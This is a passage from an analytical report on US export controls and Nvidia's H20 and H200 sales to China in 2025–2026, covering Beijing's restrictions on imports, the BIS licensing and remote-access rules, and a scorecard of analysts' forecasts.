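| January and April 2026 | H200 | none or negligible | – |
| July 2026 | H200 | under $890 million | under 30,000 |
| October 2026 | mainly H200 | $2.4 billion | 80,000 |

The last column uses prices of $12,000 for an H20 and $30,000 for an H200. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that a 25 per cent fee on 900,000 chips would raise $6.75 billion, which implies the H200 price. Kress's $2.4 billion covers all licensed chips of the Hopper generation, to which the H20 also belongs, so the total may include a few H20s.

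Nvidia also sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the quarter to July 2025, although Kress had said in May that the chip had no market there.

In the quarter to October 2026, the best of the later quarters for licensed Chinese sales, those sales made up 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. They mattered more for the capacity they added. In computing power, 80,000 H200s equal about 535,000 H20s, more than Nvidia delivered to China in the ten weeks before the April 2025 rule, but in memory bandwidth they equal only 96,000. The trade that resumed in 2026 therefore gave Chinese firms a good deal of training capacity and rather little capacity for generating text.

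### Why the experiment is spoiled

Even if Beijing had not intervened, renewed orders could not have shown whether the early 2025 orders reflected stockpiling or greater need. In the earlier inventory example, a company that uses 25,000 chips a quarter orders 100,000 because it fears a ban. Suppose it receives 30,000, roughly the share of the early 2025 orders that Nvidia filled. It runs out early in the second quarter and orders again when sales reopen. A company whose need had really grown fourfold would also order again.

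Beijing's guidance then removed most of the evidence that H20 sales could still give about why Chinese companies had wanted the chips. About three-quarters of the early 2025 orders had come from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which need Chinese regulators' approval for much of what they do. Once officials had told them to avoid the H20, sales would probably be close to zero whether the companies had wanted the chips for training, for deployment or as a precaution.

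Buyers also had reason to wait for a better chip. In August 2025 President Trump said he might allow a cut-down version of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and in December he approved the H200. At the prices above, a dollar spent on H200s buys 2.7 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H20s, but only half as much memory bandwidth. A laboratory planning a training run should therefore have waited, while a company that needed chips to generate text for its customers had much less to gain from waiting, at least before counting the servers and floor space needed for a larger number of weaker chips.

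Some companies could also afford to wait because they still had Nvidia chips in stock.

Chinese chips were also improving. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, averages two published forecasts to estimate that Chinese factories would produce chips equivalent to 390,000 H200s in 2026, most of them made by Huawei. That is about twice the computing power of all the H20s that Chinese companies wanted in early 2025. The estimate is shaky because the forecasts differ so much. The lower one assumes 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and the higher one assumes 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer model. The lower one also assumes that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits output, so production could be much higher if China solves that problem. IAPS cites IFP's range of about 227,000 to 606,000 Hopper-equivalents a year.

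While H20 sales fell to nothing, the workload grew. ByteDance's Doubao processed 14 times as many tokens a day in June 2026 as in March 2025. At Ant's speeds, the June 2026 volume would take roughly a million H20s. ByteDance must have got almost all of that computing power from sources other than newly bought H20s.

Beijing's guidance is evidence against a concentrated, state-backed effort to train a frontier model on H20s. A state that had encouraged such an effort would probably not have turned away close to a million of the chips four months after the ban interrupted delivery. Beijing may have valued Huawei's growth more, or ministries may have had different goals, but the guidance is still better evidence than outsiders' failure to find a large cluster.

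### The H200: American permission, Chinese refusal

On 13 January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences to export H200s to China and began reviewing applications case by case. Chips qualify if they fall below limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. A laboratory in the United States must test them before export, so they pass through American customs and incur a 25 per cent import tariff, announced on 14 January. The tariff takes the place of an export fee, which the constitution forbids. Exporters must also certify that Chinese sales will not delay American orders, and must supply the buyer's security plans and a list of its remote users in China and certain other countries.

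The rule caps exports of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. CNAS calculated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s, because Nvidia had sold an estimated 2 million, about 85 per cent of them to American customers. Adding AMD's comparable chip brings the limit to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. IAPS expected the cap to rise by some 150,000 a quarter at first, while CNAS expected little growth because American buyers had moved on to newer chips.

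Beijing let in far fewer H200s than the cap allowed, so the cap did not matter. Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". CNAS suggests that this vagueness kept demand for Huawei's chips growing and left Beijing something to bargain with before a summit planned for April.

By May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, among them Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In mid-July an American official said deliveries had started in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, called the shipments negligible.

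The Information reported the same month that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, repeats the report's details that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips and that Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where they could.

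This division of labour largely explains why H20 sales never recovered. Beijing was willing to import chips for training, where Nvidia's hardware and software were hardest to replace, but it reserved inference for domestic suppliers, and the H20 is an inference chip. Sales would have collapsed under this policy even if every H20 ordered in early 2025 had been meant for chatbots and chatbot use had kept growing. The collapse is therefore not evidence that deployment had been overstated.

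In August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle. Companies could ship them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong cannot supply the power to run them.

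Ten thousand H200s have the computing power of 67,000 H20s. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved on its H800s, they could repeat the V3 training run in 12 days. But they would add little to the capacity a company needs to serve hundreds of millions of users. The small deliveries therefore fit Beijing's stated purpose quite well.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $18 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China over the two quarters to October came to less than $3.3 billion, enough for about 110,000. Nvidia may still have owned most of the stock and not booked it as sold, much of it may have come through other channels, or the sources may have been wrong. If the number is right, it is a rare public count of chips in storage, and it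 exceeds the total number of H20s Nvidia delivered in early 2025.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Where the guidance did not reach

Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries without importing them. How much they rented is uncertain, but both Nvidia and the US government considered it enough to restrict. Nvidia told its overseas cloud partners that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese customers (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). A week later, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in third countries. A data centre now needs a licence for such chips if it provides "significant" computing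 to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). From 19 November, exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That would be 10 to 14 per cent of data-centre revenue at the latest quarter's rate, and three to four times the value of the early 2025 H20 orders. Not all of this is Chinese demand, because the rule also covers local companies in the five countries, but even half would be far more than Nvidia was selling directly to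 China.

Chinese companies probably use the chips they rent overseas more for training than for inference. A company that trains a model in Malaysia has to send its data there once and bring the finished parameters home, whereas serving Chinese users from there would send every question across the border. The chips on offer abroad were also better suited to training than the H20. Technopolis News, a small outlet, reports that all the leading Chinese models show signs of training on Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer, Dan Fisher-Owens, who thinks this may have happened in data centres outside China. However, ByteDance has a very large business outside China through TikTok and needs computing near those users for inference.

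Prices inside China rose steeply. By the end of October 2026, a seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Servers with Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally import, were offered for more than 20 million yuan. These are quotes from one anonymous source rather than completed sales. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that on 21 October a Chinese university chose a supplier for two H200 cards at a public price of 437,350 yuan each. That is about $66,000, more than twice the $30,000 export price, though the card is a different version from the one in the eight-chip servers.

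Beijing was shrinking supply, which could explain some or all of the tripling in price, but buyers must still have valued the chips highly to pay so much. In early 2025, the rent for a machine with eight H100s had fallen by more than half, and provincial data centres could not find tenants. By late 2026, companies were bidding up a chip with the same computing power as the H100. Demand for training hardware therefore seems to have grown a lot after the H20 orders, so its strength in 2026 is not evidence that it was strong in the spring of 2025.

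Domestic chips also absorbed some of the demand. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues that the H200 arrived too late because Chinese chips had already cornered the market. Purchases of Chinese chips fit growing deployment, given where Beijing wanted companies to use them. But they are weaker evidence than open-market sales would be, because companies were partly following instructions. Companies may have bought more chips than they could use well, or fewer than they needed because factories could not make enough.

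Tencent's continuing shortage of chips for its cloud customers suggests that China had too few. A cloud company has some interest in telling investors that it could sell more if it had the hardware. But Tencent was still short in May 2026, after a year in which it could rent chips abroad, buy them from Huawei and draw on its old stock, so the shortage was probably not temporary.

The closest thing to a repeat of the H20 orders came in October 2026, when Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. The combined list price was more than $35 billion, or about $11,700 per card, almost exactly what an H20 had cost. In early 2025, the same companies had asked for about a million H20s, worth more than $12 billion. They were again ordering the Nvidia product they could still buy,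 and the new orders were worth nearly three times as much.

This suggests that the need behind the earlier orders lasted, at least in the loose sense that the biggest buyers still wanted very large numbers of modest chips a year and a half later. Workstation cards are poorly suited to big training runs, so the order also suggests that the chips were meant for deployment, although some Chinese developers have trained models on desktop hardware. Buying ahead remains just as plausible an explanation as before, because by October 2026 these companies had lost access to one Nvidia chip after another and had little reason to think that the RTX Pro 5500 would stay on sale for long.

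## What analysts got right and wrong

Most people who wrote about the H20 in 2025 described the chip fairly accurately. They made more mistakes about what the orders were for and whether sales would resume. Their most serious mistake was to overlook that Beijing could refuse the chips.

### How to score a claim

Judging a claim fairly requires a record of who made it and when, what they could have known, and what happened afterwards. Analysts can get the facts wrong or draw the wrong conclusion from them. Hausenloy made a factual error in April 2025 by saying that Nvidia had "sold" $16 billion of H20s, when the source had reported orders. Someone who started from the correct figure and concluded that China was building one giant training cluster made an error of inference.

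A reasonable forecast can also turn out wrong. In mid-July 2025, an analyst who expected large H20 sales could not have foreseen that China's internet regulator would summon Nvidia on 31 July, but could have known that Beijing had been discouraging foreign chips for years.

Some claims can't be judged right or wrong. Nobody can test a prediction about what Chinese companies would do with a million more H20s, because the chips never arrived, or observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls.

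### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025 as investors reacted to the idea that cheaper models would need fewer chips. Many investors may only have thought that weaker demand had become more likely, so the fall in the share price was not a precise forecast.

The opposite argument is that lower costs raise use. The number of chips needed depends on two things:

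chips needed = number of answers × chip time per answer ÷ time available per chip

If a new method cuts the chip time per answer by 90 per cent, companies need fewer chips only if the number of answers people ask for grows less than tenfold. If it grows 20-fold, they need twice as many chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Gregory Allen of CSIS compared it with the history of computers, which became more than a billion times as efficient over seven decades while people bought far more of them.

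The main error was to infer that more efficient AI models would reduce demand for chips. Investors could have known in January that this was wrong. According to RAND, better algorithms had halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months for 12 years, which amounts to a roughly 262,000-fold reduction. Developers had kept buying more chips throughout. Many commentators also mistook the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run for the whole cost of the model.

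Nvidia's later sales clearly contradict the prediction that fewer chips would be needed. Its data-centre revenue was $41 billion in the quarter to July 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. These sales do not show how much of the growth came from cheaper models, since companies were also spending more on training and on models that write much longer answers.

Sales in early 2025 were a weaker test. Alvin Nguyen, a Forrester analyst quoted by Nolan, pointed out that Nvidia already had more demand than it could supply. A drop in demand would first have shortened the queue of buyers without lowering sales.

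Nolan took the rush for H20s as a sign that efficient models increase the demand for chips. But a company that feared a ban would have ordered more chips even if DeepSeek had not changed its needs. American demand is better evidence because American buyers faced no ban. Allen noted in March that Amazon's rental prices for H100s had jumped after DeepSeek's releases, and that the four largest American buyers planned to spend nearly 50 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024. The rental prices are more useful than the spending plans, because companies may have planned their annual spending before they heard of R1.

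### What the export controls had done

RAND's commentary of February 2025 and Allen's March paper both argued that DeepSeek's success did not show that export controls were futile. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023, so the model was a test of the flawed first rules rather than the corrected ones.

This judgement has held up. In January 2026, a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted a figure from Nvidia records of 2.788 million H800-hours to train V3. DeepSeek had already published the same figure, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it, and the records are therefore weak independent confirmation.

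Allen also thought the controls were hurting DeepSeek. He quoted its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Liang had no obvious reason to exaggerate this to a Chinese interviewer, although a founder may find it convenient to blame a foreign government for a shortage. Allen's suggestion that China might already have been ahead in AI without the controls cannot be tested.

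RAND was right that the H20 mattered mainly for deployment, and it urged Washington to restrict the chip two months before Washington did. It is much harder to tell whether the restriction slowed Chinese deployment. Only about three months passed between the licence requirement and Washington's promise of new licences. Beijing began discouraging purchases soon afterwards, so any shortage of H20s after that was partly China's own choice.

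Allen's forecast for Huawei was probably too high. He expected China to have "millions of chips within the next year or two", at least if one counts Huawei's Ascend chips. His sources told him that Huawei had used shell companies to have TSMC make more than 2 million dies. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two. If about three-quarters of the chips survived assembly, 2 million dies would yield 750,000 chips. Allen expected Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, to provide many more.

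Later estimates were lower. Rhodium Group reported in July 2025 that US government sources put Huawei's capacity for that year at 200,000 Ascend chips, while others projected 700,000 or more. For 2026, CNAS averaged two forecasts, 300,000 and 700,000. Together, these estimates give roughly 500,000 to 1.4 million chips for 2025 and 2026. However, Allen's two-year period ends in March 2027, and the chip count would be higher if Huawei used some dies for the older 910B, which needs only one die per chip.

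Allen also called it plausible, and perhaps even likely, that China would pool its chips. With help from Huawei and the government, DeepSeek might take over H800s and H100s already in the country to build a large training centre, and use Ascend chips or H20s for inference. No public evidence of such pooling has appeared. In 2026 Beijing reportedly gave Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek separate permission to buy H200s, which suggests it was supplying competitors rather than merging their resources.

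### How a claim about DeepSeek's chips grew

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security. The committee relied on a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The H20s made up half of these chips but provided only about 16 per cent of their total 16-bit computing power.

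In its press release that day, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the House Select Committee on China described the same estimate differently, writing that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". A company can have access to 60,000 chips without using them all to develop a model, and it may have bought some after the model was finished.

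The claim had become even stronger by July, when the House Select Committee on China wrote in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) that, according to its April report, H20s were "instrumental" in enabling R1. The April report's findings on chips do not establish this. They list H20s among the chips DeepSeek probably had but do not show which ones it used for R1.

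The stronger claim could still be true, since DeepSeek might have used H20s to generate practice answers during R1's reinforcement learning, work that suits the chip. But DeepSeek's published figures for late February 2025 show that it served customers on H800s while it was short of servers. If it already had 30,000 H20s, about seven times what that traffic needed, it is odd that it did not use them to relieve the shortage. SemiAnalysis may have overestimated the number, the chips may still have been on order, or DeepSeek and its parent may have needed them for research.

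The committee also wrote in July, incorrectly, that the H20 ban had closely followed its report. The government had notified Nvidia of the ban on 9 April, a week before the report came out.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, made a better argument in the same July statement. He wrote that Washington should compare the H20 with what Chinese manufacturers could supply in quantity, not with the best chips on sale in America. Even if the H20 was outdated by American standards, it could still be valuable to a Chinese buyer who could not get enough Huawei chips.

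### The case for reopening sales, and the case against

On 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision to reopen H20 sales. He said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and described the H20 as only America's "fourth best" chip (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). According to a fuller account in Quartz, he also said that China was more than capable of building its own chips, so America should stay one step ahead to keep China buying.

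David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued the same day that the sales would take business from Huawei (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). Nvidia's Jensen Huang, in Beijing the next day, was upbeat about the H20's prospects but said production would take time to increase once orders came in (AP, *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*, 2025).

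Lutnick and Sacks assumed that Chinese companies would be free to buy the chips they preferred. Beijing discouraged them from buying H20s, so the two officials' strategy never got a real test. If Nvidia had sold a million H20s, Huawei might have lost customers, or it might still have sold every chip it could make.

Lutnick's remark may even have helped defeat the policy he was defending. Chinese leaders found it insulting and intensified their efforts to move companies away from foreign chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware. Beijing also had other reasons, some of them older than the remark. Rhodium Group noted that China's planning agency had issued energy-efficiency rules in 2024 that technically barred new H20 installations.

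On 28 July, 20 former officials and policy specialists asked Lutnick to restore the ban. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), correctly described the $16 billion as orders. But the signers wrote that Chinese laboratories had ordered the chips in bulk to develop more advanced models. The orders could not show what the chips were for, and the buyers' own accounts pointed mostly to serving customers.

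The signers predicted that if Washington relaxed its controls, China's next generation of frontier AI would be "built on the backs of the H20". Washington did relax them, but the new H20s did not arrive because Beijing refused them, which the signers had not allowed for. The failed forecast therefore doesn't show that they were wrong about the chip's usefulness.

They also argued that every H20 sent to China used scarce manufacturing resources that could have gone to American customers. That was a fair point about new production, but Nvidia already had 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s. Keeping those out of China could not free the factory time already used to make them.

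Some evidence supports their expectation that the Chinese military would use the resulting models. Moolenaar's January 2026 letter cites a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, for reports that military hospitals and mobilisation planners had begun using DeepSeek's models. These reports do not show that the military ran the models on H20s.

Sacks later acknowledged the problem with his argument. In December 2025, after President Trump approved the H200, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips", and said this was because they wanted semiconductor independence (Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives, 2025). He was relying on press coverage, but events over the next few months largely supported his claim.

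### Forecasts of H20 sales

Financial analysts expected much of Nvidia's lost business to return. The investment bank William Blair estimated that Nvidia's revenue from China could reach about $20 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2026, according to TipRanks. That would have meant another $14.5 billion in the second half of the year. Oninvest's *Strong growth momentum* reported that the analyst Ben Reitzes thought nearly all of the $8 billion quarterly shortfall might return by the quarter ending in January. But Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s to China in the quarter ending in October, and the business never recovered.

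Bernstein was also optimistic, but it noted that being assured of licences was not quite the same as having them (*NVIDIA’s H20 green light may spark billions in recovered China sales* (2025)). That caution was sensible, but Beijing proved to be a bigger obstacle than licensing.

TrendForce was more cautious. Its *2025 China Market* (2025) reported on 22 July that there had been no significant additional orders and that Chinese customers were waiting for a newer Nvidia product. It described the market at the time and did not forecast a collapse, but it correctly separated Nvidia's preparations to sell chips from customers' decisions to buy them. Nvidia's order for another 300,000 H20s, which became public a week later, showed only what Nvidia hoped to sell.

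Prices also gave some reason for caution about the strength of demand. On 15 July, a server distributor quoted 1.25 million yuan for an H20 system with the larger memory, almost the same as in early March (TrendForce, 2025). If buyers badly needed more chips, three months of interrupted supply should have raised the price. But the quote came just after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, and the news may already have brought the price down.

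The same article carried a report that Nvidia had $4.5 billion worth of H20 inventory, enough for a quarter's demand in China. The dollar figure was wrong, but the estimate of a quarter's supply was about right. The $4.5 billion was Nvidia's accounting charge, of which only $1.9 billion was for inventory. At $12,000 each, the 600,000 to 700,000 finished chips would have sold for $7.2 billion to $8.4 billion, and Nvidia had planned to sell about $8 billion in the quarter after the ban.

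The Swiss bank UBS welcomed the reopening but warned investors about geopolitical uncertainty. The warning was sound, though too general to judge as a forecast.

### Heim and Miller in August 2025

President Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said Huawei had a similar chip. Lennart Heim of RAND and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, discussed the H20 on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* soon afterward, when Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia. Heim replied that the H20 was poor at computing but had more memory bandwidth than any Chinese chip, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.2 for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

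Heim thought quantity mattered even more. If Huawei could make 200,000 Ascends in a year and Nvidia sold China a million H20s, Nvidia would supply five times as many chips and slightly more than six times the total memory bandwidth. This gap was a good reason to doubt that Huawei could quickly replace the H20, but it did not mean that China would choose to buy a million of them.

Heim expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall even if sales remained legal. He compared Nvidia with Intel, which can still sell processors in China although the government steers official buyers towards domestic ones. He was right about the direction, but H20 sales fell much faster than the Intel comparison would suggest.

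The host, Jordan Schneider, said that demand was "not going anywhere" and that Beijing's warnings would not stop Alibaba from buying. He reasoned that Beijing might be pretending not to want the chips to make it easier for Washington to approve them, which was plausible at the time. He was wrong about purchases but probably right about demand, since the largest Chinese companies were still ordering Nvidia products in large numbers in October 2026.

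Miller suggested that Beijing may have issued the warnings because it feared spying, wanted to protect Huawei's sales, or wanted to press Nvidia to lobby Washington for more concessions. Beijing's later behaviour best fits the wish to protect Huawei, because in 2026 it let in some H200s for training but wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. If it had only been bargaining for a better chip, it would probably have let in many more H200s. But it might have been holding out for something else, such as access to high-bandwidth memory, and its security agencies may also have been worried about spying.

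### Ten claims and their outcomes

| Who and when | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, January 2025 | Cheaper models will reduce demand for chips | Nvidia's data-centre sales grew strongly through October 2026 | Wrong inference |
| RAND, February 2025 | DeepSeek's success reflects gaps in the early controls | Later records also name the H800 as V3's training chip | Right |
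| CSIS, March 2025 | China will have millions of Huawei AI chips within two years | Estimates for 2025 and 2026 total 0.5 to 1.4 million | Probably too high, still open |
| House Select Committee on China, July 2025 | H20s were instrumental to R1 | No public record shows which chips DeepSeek used for R1 | Unsupported, untestable so far |
| Lutnick and Sacks, July 2025 | H20 sales will keep China buying American chips and weaken Huawei | Beijing discouraged purchases | Wrong about sales, untestable on Huawei |
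| William Blair, July 2025 | China revenue could grow by $14.5 billion in half a year | H20 sales were $50 million in the quarter to October | Wrong |
| TrendForce, July 2025 | Customers have not placed significant additional orders | H20 sales stayed close to zero | Right |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, July 2025 | China will build its next frontier models on H20s if sales resume | Very few new H20s arrived | Wrong forecast, usefulness untested |
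| Heim, August 2025 | Nvidia's share in China will fall even if sales are legal | H20 sales collapsed | Right |
| Schneider, August 2025 | Beijing's warnings will not stop Alibaba from buying | Large H20 orders did not return | Wrong about purchases |

### Recurring mistakes

Some writers counted orders as sales, or counted chips a company might own as chips it had used to train a model. Both errors make a claim more alarming, and readers who see only the final version cannot detect them. The former officials avoided the first error by writing that companies had "placed orders". Allen was similarly careful about DeepSeek. He attributed the estimate of its chips to SemiAnalysis and did not say that V3 had needed all of them.

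The investment site I/O Fund made a related mistake when it compared a $12 billion forecast for H20 sales with Nvidia's $17.1 billion of revenue from China and called the result significantly higher. The revenue figure included gaming chips and other products, so it did not show that H20 sales had beaten the forecast.

A company can use the same text generation to serve customers or to produce training data, so the label "inference chip" misled people on both sides of the debate. Some supporters of the sales took it to mean that the H20 could not help build better models. Some opponents, including those who signed the July letter, knew that inference improves reasoning models and concluded that the buyers must want the chips for frontier development. RAND and Heim avoided both errors by explaining the two uses. Somala and Leicht also recognised both, although they disagreed about what Washington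 should do.

Adding up rival companies' orders made them look like a single project. IFP encouraged this reading by comparing the orders with the Colossus cluster, and I/O Fund repeated the comparison for investors. A total for all of China is useful for estimating how many users its companies could serve, but it is a poor guide to the largest model any one of them could train. Allen also imagined combining different companies' chips, but he said this would take government help, so readers could judge how likely that was.

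Sales needed permission from both Washington and Beijing, but some forecasters considered only Washington. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst in July 2025 had thought Washington was 90 per cent likely to grant licences and Beijing 50 per cent likely to allow large purchases. If the two decisions were independent, sales had a 45 per cent chance of resuming, and the expected value of William Blair's extra $14.5 billion was about $6.5 billion. The decisions probably weren't independent, since Lutnick's defence of the sales gave Beijing another reason to refuse.

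Rhodium Group came closest to predicting that Beijing would interfere. In a July note, it questioned the assumption that Beijing would not, and named the internet regulator's security powers and the energy-efficiency rules as tools Beijing could use. But it still expected Nvidia to find buyers easily in the near term. In August, after Beijing had begun to object, Miller raised the possibility that Nvidia might win American approval but not China's.
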